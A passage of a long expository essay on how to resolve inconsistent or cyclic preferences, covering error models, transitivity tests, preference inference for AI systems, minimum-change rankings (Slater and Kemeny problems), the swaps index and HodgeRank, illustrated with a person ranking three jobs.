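Suppose Ana really ranks the jobs P, Q, R, but has a 10 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer each time she compares two of them. She will give her actual three answers if she gets P against Q right, Q against R right and R against P wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. She could also produce the reverse cycle by making the other two mistakes, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. So about 9 in every 100 people like Ana would give cyclic answers, even though they all have a consistent ranking.

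This explanation doesn't show which answer was the mistake. One slip could produce Ana's cycle from the ranking P, Q, R, from Q, R, P, or from R, P, Q. If all three rankings were equally likely before she answered and she is equally reliable on every question, her answers give no reason to choose between them.

Repeating the question helps show whether an inconsistency is a random error. If Ana prefers P to R and errs 10 per cent of the time, she should choose R about twice in 20 attempts. If she chooses R 18 times, random error is not a plausible explanation.

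### Preferences that vary from day to day

People may also give different answers because they want different things at different times. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a student who offers his adviser two possible places for each meeting. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time, so her majority choices form a cycle. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her preferences on any given day are transitive.

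By the majority standard that Tversky used in 1969, the adviser would be intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues propose a different test, which allows a person's ranking to change from one moment to the next but requires it to be transitive at every moment. Let p(x, y) be the probability that the person chooses x over y. Then for any three options,

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose someone ranks x above y 90 per cent of the time and y above z 90 per cent of the time. Each ranking fails 10 per cent of the time, so both hold at least 80 per cent of the time, and x must therefore be above z at least that often. Someone who chose x over z only 70 per cent of the time would fail the test, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. The adviser passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

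Ana might rank the jobs by interest on some days and by pay on others. If the questions came on different days, this could easily produce her three answers. But it could not produce a cycle in her majority choices, because the adviser's majority cycle needed three different rankings and Ana has only two. She would choose P over Q and Q over R on interest days and R over P on pay days, and the two kinds of day can't both make up more than half the total.

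Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to 107 datasets, each combining many people's answers, from earlier studies. Twelve datasets broke the inequalities, but only four did so to a statistically significant degree, about as many as one would expect if none of the violations were real. Of the eight students in Tversky's main experiment, six broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly, and another was borderline.

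They also repeated the experiment with 18 University of Illinois students, without selecting them in advance as Tversky had. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, one had gambles with equal expected values, and one offered non-cash prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Only one student significantly violated the test, in both cash sets. The test was fairly sensitive, detecting 76.6 per cent of randomly generated violations in simulations.

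Counting cycles would have given a different impression. Some students whose answers passed the test produced far more cycles than others. The number of cycles is generally a poor measure of how far someone is from a consistent ranking. If a person ranks 102 options correctly by size, except for preferring the smallest to the largest, that single reversal creates 100 cycles of three options.

These results weaken the evidence that people's preferences are intransitive, but they don't show that people have stable rankings. A person whose ranking changed every day could still pass the test. Regenwetter and colleagues also concede that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

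The test is disputed. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts it with a preferred approach that separates preferences from errors by repeating each question within a session, on the assumption that preferences stay the same during that session. Someone who errs 10 per cent of the time should contradict themselves on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of repeated questions, so the error rate can be estimated from how often people contradict themselves. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people's majority choices were cyclic, as a simplified version of Tversky's weighing model predicts. The two sets of findings can both be true, since the adviser's majority choices were also cyclic.

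### Inferring utilities from inconsistent choices

Computer scientists face the same problem when they try to work out someone's utility function from a record of choices. Each choice implies that the chosen option had at least as much expected utility as the alternative, but when the choices are inconsistent, these inequalities can't all be true. According to *Utility Extraction*, an article on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, methods that assume consistency can recover only trivial utility functions from real behaviour.

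In *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, Nielsen and Jensen (2004) treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. They describe two algorithms, one of which also suits a person whose preferences change over time. In *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, a student project that Nielsen supervised, Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005) distinguish more explicitly between noise, where the record of a choice may be wrong, and a change in what the person wants.

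Whether an inconsistency comes from a random mistake or a change in preferences affects which choices to discount. Suppose Ana chose P over R in January and R over P in June. If one of these choices was a random mistake, we can't tell which from the dates. If her preferences changed, both choices were right when she made them, and the June one is the better guide to what she wants now.

### Modelling specific biases

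Many mistakes are systematic. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, averaging over more of their choices would only strengthen the impression that they want to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, account for such mistakes by including false beliefs and temptation in their model of how people choose.

Hyperbolic discounting models temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. For a person with k = 1 and delays measured in days, 100 dollars today is worth 100, while 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55. If we move both rewards 30 days into the future, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one. When the thirtieth day arrives, they will change their mind and take the 100.

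In one of their examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. She doesn't foresee that she will be tempted, and she eats at the doughnut shop instead. Beth has similar preferences but knows herself better, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Someone who saw only where they ate would conclude that Alice prefers doughnuts and Beth prefers the café.

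To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues consider a large range of possible people who differ in their utilities, beliefs, impatience and randomness in choosing. They calculate how likely each would have been to take the observed route, then use Bayes' theorem to work out which are most probable. Often several explanations remain. If a noodle bar on Beth's longer route is closed, for example, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

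They also considered someone who ate at the doughnut shop on two outings and took Beth's detour to eat at the café on a third. Their model put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59 per cent, whereas a model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to an even split, and it tests only whether the model agrees with human observers, because the person was imaginary and had no real preferences to check against.

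### Missing details

The economist Amartya Sen described cases in which choices look inconsistent only because the description of the options leaves out a relevant detail. At a dinner party, a guest who would like an apple declines the last one in the bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. If the options are described only as "an apple" and "nothing", adding a second apple reverses the guest's preference. Taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one, so taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options.

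In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine, which changes what they expect having tea to be like.

Ana's cycle might have a similar explanation. Perhaps her family depends on her income, and she would feel she had let them down by giving up 6,000 a year for a more interesting job, but not by giving up 3,000. If we write P* for "job P after turning down 6,000 more", her three answers are that P is better than Q, Q better than R, and R better than P*. These fit the ranking P, Q, R, P*, so she has no cycle and nothing to revise.

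Regret can do the same for the Allais choices. Someone who takes the gamble in the first pair and wins nothing has thrown away a guaranteed 100 million francs. Let r stand for that outcome and 0 for simply winning nothing. The usual answers now require

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(r)

and

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

Both can hold if r is bad enough. For example, if u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.2, both hold whenever u(r) is below −1. On these figures, the regret would have to lower utility by more than winning 100 million raises it.

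The explanation also depends on what kind of regret the person feels. Suppose again that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the result and the person sees which one comes up. With ticket 1, the riskier option pays nothing and the other pays 100 million, in both pairs of choices. If people regret missing out on what the other option would have paid, they should feel the same regret in both pairs, and their choices still contradict each other. The re-description removes the contradiction only if giving up a guaranteed prize is especially painful. One could test this by asking the person whether it is, or by seeing whether their answers change when the tickets are in front of them.

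### Which differences may count

A questioner who may add any detail when re-describing options can remove every contradiction from anyone's judgements. For example, the description of each of Ana's options could include the job she turned down, giving options such as "P rather than Q", "Q rather than R" and "R rather than P". Each of her judgements would then compare two options that appear in no other judgement, so the judgements couldn't link into a cycle.

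The philosopher John Broome used this to challenge a popular view of rationality in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009). He describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, also believes that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Most people who accept transitivity but have no view about what people should want are moderate Humeans.

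Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Maurice can escape the charge of intransitivity by distinguishing staying at home when he could have gone to Rome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He ranks the first above Rome and the second below mountaineering.

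Cowardice seems a legitimate reason to distinguish the two outcomes. But if any difference were enough to distinguish outcomes, transitivity would rule out no pattern of choices. Broome therefore proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Anyone who accepts this has to say that some preferences are irrational by themselves, which a moderate Humean denies.

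One response lets the person set the limit. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the moderate Humean on the ground that standard decision theory already assumes that a description of the options captures everything relevant. Transitivity applies once we have such a description, and how to arrive at it is a separate question. If Ana says it makes no difference to her which job she turned down, we have no basis for distinguishing "P rather than Q" from "P rather than R", so her preferences are still cyclic.

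This is a real constraint, but it relies on Ana to report what she cares about. She could invent a detail to avoid admitting a mistake, or fail to notice one that influenced her. Broome's limit avoids that problem but requires someone to decide which preferences are reasonable. Another option is to keep the simple descriptions and conclude that rationality doesn't always require transitivity.

### Conflicts that remain

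Suppose Ana gives the same three answers every week, so they are not random slips, and says that no further detail about the jobs matters to her. Her answers may then reflect two conflicting considerations rather than an underlying ranking.

Resolving a conflict like this is different from correcting an error. If Ana had ranked the jobs P, Q, R all along, discounting her preference for R over P would recover that ranking. In a real conflict, giving up that preference means giving up something she cares about, and she could equally have given up one of the others. To choose, she needs something beyond the three verdicts, such as a principle she accepts or a view about which of the two considerations should take priority. She may also prefer to leave the matter unsettled until she has to take a job.

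### Why behaviour can't settle the question

It would be convenient if enough observation could tell us which explanation was correct. Ana's case suggests that it can't. Suppose we know that she always follows the threshold rule, under which interest decides unless the pay gap exceeds 5,000. At least three accounts of what she wants fit everything she does:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | Her mistakes |
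|---|---|---|
| Interesting work, so P, then Q, then R | She picks the job she wants, unless a much bigger salary dazzles her | R over P |
| Money, so R, then Q, then P | She picks the job she wants, but overlooks small differences in pay and goes by interest instead | P over Q and Q over R |
| P rather than Q, Q rather than R, and R rather than P | She always picks what she wants | None |

These accounts predict the same choice between any two jobs, so watching Ana make more of these choices won't show which account is right. But someone choosing a job to help her should pick P if she wants interesting work and R if she wants money.

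Stuart Armstrong and the machine-learning researcher Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start by assuming that an observer knows a person's policy, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. They then divide the policy into two parts. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's rationality and biases. A pair of a planner and a reward function is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. Their argument then runs as follows:

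1. Any reward function is compatible with any policy. For a given R and π, just take the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. So behaviour alone rules out no account of what a person wants.
2. The obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.
3. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a program that generates the pair can also generate the policy by applying p to R.
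4. Three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. In one, the person wants nothing and simply acts as π specifies. In another, the person wants only to do whatever π specifies at each moment, and succeeds perfectly. In the last, the person wants to avoid doing what π specifies, and fails every time.
5. So a preference for simplicity favours these absurd pairs at least as much as a sensible one, up to a small difference in program length.
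6. Reversing a sensible account costs almost nothing either. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again. The reversed person wants the exact opposite of what the sensible account says, and is mistaken about how to get it.

The conclusion depends on using a reasonable programming language, since an artificial language could give the sensible pair a one-character program. It also doesn't establish that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. An accurate account of someone's biases would need a lot of numerical detail, for example to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Even without the conjecture, simplicity can't distinguish a sensible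 account from its reverse.

Mistakes here could do serious harm. Regret is the difference between the best achievable result and the actual one. If we assume nothing about the planner, then for anything an AI system does on a person's behalf, some reward function compatible with that person's behaviour would give the system at least half the maximum possible regret.

We might do better by looking at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls an opponent's bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose to flatter her opponent, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could see that her reasoning used the cards and not his confidence, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But for a human, we would first have to work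 out which brain processes represent cards, confidence and winning.

Asking Ana which of her choices were mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem either, because her reply is also behaviour that needs interpreting. Such replies can depend on the order of the questions, and people tend to miss their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions that observation can't supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing well. They call these normative assumptions.

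Each method for dealing with contradictory answers makes at least one assumption of this kind:

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Discounting a random mistake | The person has a ranking, and each answer is more likely to be right than wrong |
| Regenwetter and colleagues' test | The person has a complete ranking at every moment, and repeated choices are independent |
| Nielsen and Jensen's method | A true utility function exists, and departures from it are random |
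| Evans and colleagues' method | The model includes the biases that actually affected the choices |
| Re-describing the options | Someone can say which differences between options matter |
| Keeping the conflict | Answers that a person repeats and stands by express what they care about |

These assumptions needn't be arbitrary. People often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. In simple settings, an observer who makes fairly limited assumptions can also learn a lot about a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) examines yes-or-no decisions where a person must weigh one kind of mistake against another, as a doctor does when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Under some added assumptions, an observer can work out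 exactly how the person weighs the two mistakes, even if the person doesn't choose optimally. This is easier when the decisions are more uncertain.

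## Restoring consistency by changing the fewest judgements

When no ranking fits all the judgements, one way to resolve the conflict is to adopt the ranking that requires changing the fewest of them. niplav worked this method out in detail for options that involve no risk.

### Counting changes

In niplav's diagrams, each arrow runs from the preferred option to the less preferred one. In a ranking without ties, exactly one arrow joins each pair of options, and no arrows form a cycle. A ranking of n options therefore has N = n(n−1)/2 arrows.

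The distance between a person's judgements and a ranking is the number of arrows we must add or remove to turn one into the other. Filling a gap counts as 1 because it adds an arrow. Breaking a tie also counts as 1 because it removes one of the tie's two arrows. Reversing a judgement counts as 2 because it removes the old arrow and adds a new one.

Ana has three arrows: P to Q, Q to R and R to P. There are six possible rankings of her jobs:

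| Ranking | Judgements reversed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | R over P | 2 |
| Q, R, P | P over Q | 2 |
| R, P, Q | Q over R | 2 |
| P, R, Q | Q over R, R over P | 4 |
| Q, P, R | P over Q, R over P | 4 |
| R, Q, P | P over Q, Q over R | 4 |

Three rankings tie for first place, the same three from which a single slip could have produced her cycle. The strengths she gave would break the tie, since R over P is her weakest preference, but this method doesn't use strengths. It rules out R, Q, P, the ranking by pay. The ranking by interest, P, Q, R, remains because she based two of her three judgements on interest.

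### Two ways to find the nearest ranking

The obvious method is exhaustive search, which measures the distance from the judgements to every possible ranking and keeps the nearest. This always works, but n options have n! rankings, which is 5,040 for seven options, about 3.6 million for ten and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

niplav's second method works in steps:

1. Find the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. Computer scientists call this a minimum feedback arc set. If several sets tie for smallest, find them all.
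2. Remove one of these sets from the diagram.
3. List every ranking that agrees with all the remaining arrows, and add the arrows needed to complete it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other sets.

For example, suppose Ana also considers job T, which her threshold rule puts below R but above both P and Q. Her six arrows now form three cycles: P, Q, R; Q, R, T; and P, Q, R, T. Only the arrow from Q to R belongs to all three. Removing it leaves R, T, P, Q as the only possible ranking.

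Adding T has broken the tie between her original three jobs, which are now ranked R, P, Q. Suppose she had instead considered job O, which is more interesting than P and pays 27,000. By the same threshold rule, she prefers O to P, but prefers both Q and R to O. The arrow that all the cycles share is then P to Q, and the nearest ranking is Q, R, O, P. So the order of P, Q and R can depend on which other jobs the questioner includes, even when Ana's judgements about those three stay the same.

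The two methods always give the same results. Suppose the person's diagram has E arrows and a certain ranking requires us to remove r of them. That leaves E − r, and the ranking needs N in total, so we must add N − (E − r). The distance is

r + N − (E − r) = N − E + 2r.

N and E are the same whichever ranking we choose, so the nearest rankings are those that remove the fewest arrows. The remaining arrows all point from a higher option to a lower one and can't form a cycle, so the ones we removed form a feedback arc set. Conversely, suppose we remove a minimum feedback arc set and pick any ranking that agrees with the remaining arrows. This ranking can't agree with any of the arrows we removed, because then a smaller removal would have been enough. It therefore requires removing the fewest possible arrows, and exhaustive search would find it too.

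niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft, asked whether adding a preference is a bigger change than removing one. A reader suggested making removals cost 1.5 times as much. The calculation above shows that this would make no difference. If each removal costs x and each addition costs y, the total is y(N − E) + (x + y)r, which is still smallest when r is smallest. The relative costs would matter only if the result could contain ties or gaps, because then the possible results would have different numbers of arrows.

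### Slater's and Kemeny's problems

If a person has judged every pair of options and declared no ties, finding the nearest ranking is an older problem known as Slater's problem. *On the complexity of Slater's problems* (Hudry, 2010) defines it as finding the ranking that disagrees with the fewest arrows, given one arrow between every pair of options.

Slater's problem is NP-hard. A method guaranteed to solve it in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, would also give fast methods for many other problems that have none known. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

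niplav uses this to show that finding the nearest ranking for any set of judgements is also NP-hard. Suppose we had a fast method for it, and applied it to a complete set of judgements without ties. Every pair already has exactly one arrow, so the only useful changes are reversals, and a ranking that reverses k arrows is at distance 2k. The ranking with the fewest changes is then also the one with the fewest reversals, and our method would have solved Slater's problem. Finding just one of the nearest rankings is as hard in this sense as finding them all.

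Kemeny's problem (1959) starts from several complete rankings instead of a single set of judgements. The aim is to find the ranking that has the fewest total disagreements with them, where each pair of options that two rankings put in opposite orders counts as one disagreement. The rankings usually come from different voters, but they could also be one person's rankings on different days or by different criteria.

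For example, the adviser who prefers a different meeting place each day has three rankings:

- alumni centre, library, coffee shop
- library, coffee shop, alumni centre
- coffee shop, alumni centre, library

Each of the adviser's three daily rankings has two disagreements with each of the other two, or four in total. The three remaining orders have five each, so the daily rankings tie for the fewest disagreements, as Ana's did.

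Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains how the two problems are related. Some rankings may disagree with the majority on a pair, and the total number of these unavoidable disagreements is the same whatever we choose. Going against the majority on a pair adds further disagreements equal in number to the majority's margin. In the adviser's case, there are three unavoidable disagreements, and each pair has a margin of one. Kemeny's problem is therefore to find a feedback arc set with the smallest total margin. Madarasi (2026) points out in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that when all the margins are equal, the solutions are exactly those of Slater's problem.

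Applying Kemeny's method to Ana's two criteria, interest and pay, would not help her choose. They rank the jobs in opposite orders, so all six possible rankings tie, each with three disagreements in total across the two criteria. Her judgements about pairs are more informative because they narrow the choice to three rankings.

Kemeny's problem has been known to be hard since 1989, and in 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that it is hard even with only four rankings. The case of three remained open until July 2026, when Peters published a proof based on a construction found by an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Madarasi proved the same result independently. Madarasi's paper also identifies an easy case, in which more than two thirds of the rankings agree on each pair. The majority's preferences then contain no cycles and form the best ranking. The adviser's rankings just miss this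 condition, since exactly two thirds agree on each pair.

These results concern the worst case. A computer can easily handle one person's comparisons of seven jobs, and few people would sit through the 190 questions needed to compare every pair of twenty. This difficulty matters more when we infer preferences from large records of behaviour, and then an approximate answer may be good enough. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) describes several shortcuts. One finds the ranking that moves options the fewest places in total, which never has more than twice the minimum number of disagreements. Another, the Copeland method, ranks options by how many others they beat. For Ana's jobs P, Q, R and T, it puts R and T above P and Q, as the smallest revision does. With only her original three jobs, each beats one other, so the method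 leaves all three tied.

### What the smallest revision preserves

niplav tests the method against several conditions that a good way of resolving contradictions might satisfy.

The method leaves a consistent ranking without ties unchanged, because that ranking is at distance zero from itself and further from every other. Someone who considers P and Q equally good and prefers both to R is also consistent, but the method produces only strict orders, so it returns both P, Q, R and Q, P, R.

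If a person has made no judgements, every ranking requires N additions, so all n! rankings tie. Ties are also common when the person has made some judgements. niplav checked every possible pattern of arrows on up to five options, including patterns with gaps and two-way arrows. The counts imply that 28 per cent of patterns on three options have a single nearest ranking, compared with 16 per cent on four and 10 per cent on five. niplav conjectures that the average number of tied rankings grows without limit as options are added. These figures treat every pattern as equally likely, so they don't show how often ties would arise with real people's judgements.

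Comparing every pair of options limits how many rankings can tie for nearest, but ties can still occur. In a nearest ranking, each option must beat the one immediately below it, because otherwise swapping the two would save a reversal. Every nearest ranking is therefore a Hamiltonian path, a route along the arrows that visits each option once. *Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths of tournaments* uses this connection to put an upper limit on the number of ties. Ana's cycle reaches its limit because all three of its Hamiltonian paths are nearest rankings.

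Under this method, every nearest ranking also keeps one group of options above another if the person strictly prefers everything in the first group to everything in the second. If a ranking mixed the groups, moving the whole first group above the second without changing the order within either would undo at least one reversal and create no new ones, so the mixed ranking couldn't be a nearest one. If Ana compares her three jobs with three others that she likes less than any of them, her cycle can't move any of the original three below the new ones.

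A fourth condition requires the method to preserve the parts of a person's preferences that are already consistent. For example, someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but contradict themselves when comparing fruits with dairy products. It would be odd to resolve this by changing how they rank fruits. A consistent part is a group of options that the person has ranked without contradictions, ties or gaps, and to which no other option can be added without introducing one. The ranking of each consistent part must appear unchanged in at least one of the nearest rankings.

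The smallest revision can fail this test with only four options:

```
          a
        ↗   ↘
      c  ←——  d
        ↘   ↗
          b
```

This person prefers d to c, c to both a and b, and both a and b to d, but hasn't compared a with b. Options c and d are consistent on their own, but adding either a or b creates a cycle. The preference for d over c belongs to both cycles, and it is the only single preference whose removal breaks them both. The nearest rankings are c, a, b, d and c, b, a, d. Each requires three changes, two to reverse the preference for d over c and one to add a preference between a and b.

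This may be the right result here. The person prefers c to a and a to d, and also c to b and b to d, so two separate chains of judgements suggest that c is better than d. But niplav shows that the same thing can happen to a much larger group of options, where every nearest ranking disrupts an order that was consistent throughout. With up to three options, at least one consistent part always survives. niplav checked every pattern with four and five options, and some with six and seven, and found that the average share of consistent parts that survive starts to fall as options are added.

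### Why no method can keep every consistent part

Perhaps a different method could do better. No single ranking can preserve all three of Ana's judgements, but two rankings can do it between them: P, Q, R keeps P over Q and Q over R, and R, P, Q keeps R over P. niplav proves that with more options, the number of rankings needed can become unmanageable. The proof stacks copies of Ana's cycle on top of one another:

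1. Take n separate cycles of three options each, and suppose the person prefers every option in a higher cycle to every option in a lower one.
2. A consistent part can't contain all three options from any cycle, but it can always contain two. So each consistent part includes exactly one arrow from each cycle. There are three arrows to choose from in each, which makes 3ⁿ consistent parts.
3. A ranking can keep at most two of the three arrows in any cycle, so it can preserve at most 2ⁿ of the consistent parts.
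4. Preserving them all therefore takes at least 3ⁿ/2ⁿ, or 1.5ⁿ, rankings.

With ten cycles (30 options), there are 59,049 consistent parts. One ranking can preserve at most 1,024 of them, so we would need at least 58 rankings to preserve them all. With fifty cycles, we would need over 600 million. The number of rankings needed eventually outgrows any fixed power of the number of options.

It follows that no method that preserves every consistent part can guarantee that the number of rankings is polynomial in the number of options. Such a method cannot run in polynomial time either, because writing out the rankings would take too long. Both results hold whether or not the method looks for the smallest change.

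They matter less if we don't need a full list. In the stacked example, we can describe all the consistent parts by saying "choose one arrow from each cycle". niplav notes that a similarly short description of the rankings might exist, but suspects that other patterns of judgement have no short description. Preserving every consistent part is also a very demanding condition. We might be content to preserve the parts that the person cares about most, though we can't identify those from the arrows alone.

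### Choices from larger menus

Economists face a similar problem with records of people's choices, which are often among more than two options. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, proposed discarding as few observations as possible so that the rest are consistent. They considered a shopper for whom we know what she bought, and the prices, in several periods. If she bought one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, we infer that she preferred the first. In their diagram, each basket is a point and each inferred preference is an arrow.

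Discarding an observation removes a point along with every arrow attached to it, so this isn't quite the feedback arc set problem. Houtman and Maks's algorithm picks a point and tries both discarding it and keeping it. If it keeps the point, it draws an arrow from everything that beats the point to everything the point beats, then deletes the point from the diagram because the new arrows record its effects. Any point that ends up with an arrow to itself has to be discarded. For instance, if three baskets form a cycle and we keep the first two, the third ends up with an arrow to itself. The algorithm repeats these steps for the remaining points and abandons any line of search that can't improve on the best solution so far.

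Counting discarded observations treats every mistake as equally serious. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, proposed the swaps index as an alternative. Given a possible ranking, we look at each choice and count how many better options the person passed over. Choosing the second-best option on a menu costs 1, and choosing the worst of five costs 4. The best ranking is the one with the lowest total:

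minimise over rankings P: Σ (number of options in the menu that P places above the one chosen).

To get the index itself, we divide this minimum by the number of choices, so that it is an average per choice.

When every menu has only two options, the two measures agree, because a person can pass over at most one better option. For Ana's three judgements, both produce a tie between the same three rankings. Repeating the questions would usually break the tie. Suppose she answers each question ten times, choosing P over Q nine times, Q over R eight times and R over P six times. The ranking P, Q, R contradicts nine of her answers, compared with 13 for R, P, Q and 15 for Q, R, P. Apesteguia and Ballester show that ties almost never occur when choice frequencies can take any value.

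With larger menus, the measures can favour different rankings. Suppose a café offers soup, salad and pie on five days, and a customer chooses soup three times and salad twice. On a sixth day the soup has run out and she chooses pie over salad.

| Ranking | Choices discarded | Better options passed over |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, pie, salad | 2 | 4 |
| Soup, salad, pie | 3 | 3 |
| Salad, soup, pie | 4 | 4 |
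| Salad, pie, soup | 4 | 7 |
| Pie, soup, salad | 5 | 7 |
| Pie, salad, soup | 5 | 8 |

Houtman and Maks's measure favours soup, pie, salad, because it only needs to discard the two days when she chose salad. But if that were her true ranking, she would have chosen the worst option on the menu on both of those days. The swaps index counts each as a double mistake and favours soup, salad, pie, on which she made three small mistakes instead. (She may also just like some variety, in which case she made no mistakes and the description of her lunches left something out.)

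Which measure is better depends on how people make mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index recovers a person's true ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. This condition holds in several standard models, including ones where people misjudge each option's value at random or occasionally overlook the best option. It can fail when people don't notice everything on the menu, because they may rarely choose a good option if they seldom notice it. Even when the condition holds, Houtman and Maks's measure can get the ranking wrong, as it would if the customer's true ranking were soup, salad, pie.

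Apesteguia and Ballester also show that the swaps index is the only measure, apart from a change of scale, that satisfies seven conditions. Houtman and Maks's measure satisfies six of them. The condition it fails requires that a mistake can be broken down into comparisons of pairs, so that choosing pie when both soup and salad were better counts the same as choosing pie over soup once and pie over salad once. Anyone who thinks a careless choice is one mistake, however bad the result, has a reason to reject this condition and count discarded choices instead.

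In practice the two measures often agree. Apesteguia and Ballester applied them to an earlier experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 each made 11 choices between bundles of two goods. Seventy participants were consistent. The two measures ranked the other 58 by inconsistency in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.97. However, one participant's choices became consistent once two were discarded, but that person had passed over five better options. Another needed three choices discarded but had passed over only three better options, so the two measures ranked this pair in opposite orders.

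*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) reviews four measures, including the minimum cost index, which is the lowest cost of breaking every cycle in a shopper's revealed preferences. The index resembles a minimum feedback arc set in which some arrows cost more to remove than others.

Houtman and Maks's measure is also hard to compute. *Consistent subsets* (Heufer and Hjertstrand, 2015) reports that the original algorithm isn't feasible for larger datasets and offers two replacements, one of which is very fast but limited to choices between two goods. Finding the smallest repair can be hard even when it is easy to check whether data are consistent. In surveys, for example, a computer can quickly check whether all of a respondent's answers fit a single ideal point, but finding the largest set of answers that do is NP-hard (*A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*,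 2026).

*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) applies Houtman and Maks's idea to theories of imperfect choice. It uses constraint programming, a general technique for searching through combinations, to find the fewest choices we would have to discard to make the rest fit a given theory. We must discard one of Ana's three judgements to make the others fit a ranking of her jobs, but all three fit her threshold rule. The count therefore measures how far her judgements are from a particular standard, and a low count doesn't mean that she was trying to meet that standard.

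## Using the strength of judgements to choose a ranking

Counting changes leaves Ana with three equally good rankings because every reversal costs the same. But her preference for R over P is weaker than the other two. Suppose that reversing a judgement costs as much as its strength:

| Ranking | Judgements reversed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | R over P | 1 |
| Q, R, P | P over Q | 2 |
| R, P, Q | Q over R | 2 |
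| P, R, Q | Q over R, R over P | 3 |
| Q, P, R | P over Q, R over P | 3 |
| R, Q, P | P over Q, Q over R | 4 |

The ranking with the lowest total strength of changed judgements is now P, Q, R, the ranking by interest. This is Kemeny's calculation with strengths in place of majority margins, so finding the best ranking is no easier for a computer than when we count changes. It also requires more from Ana, because we can add strengths only if a strength of 2 is twice a strength of 1 and she used the same scale for all three answers.

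### HodgeRank

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed a method called HodgeRank that avoids searching through rankings. It gives each option a score and makes the differences between scores match the strengths as closely as possible. Write Y(x, y) for the strength of the person's preference for x over y, with a minus sign if they prefer y. HodgeRank chooses the scores s that minimise

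Σ (s(x) − s(y) − Y(x, y))²,

where the sum covers every pair the person has compared. This is the method of least squares, which statisticians also use to fit a line to scattered points.

With only three jobs, we can find Ana's scores by hand:

1. Whatever the scores, the differences s(P) − s(Q), s(Q) − s(R) and s(R) − s(P) add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.
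2. Her strengths around the same cycle add up to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. So any scores leave a total of 5 unexplained.
3. The sum of squares is smallest when the three judgements share this total equally, which leaves 5/3 unexplained in each.
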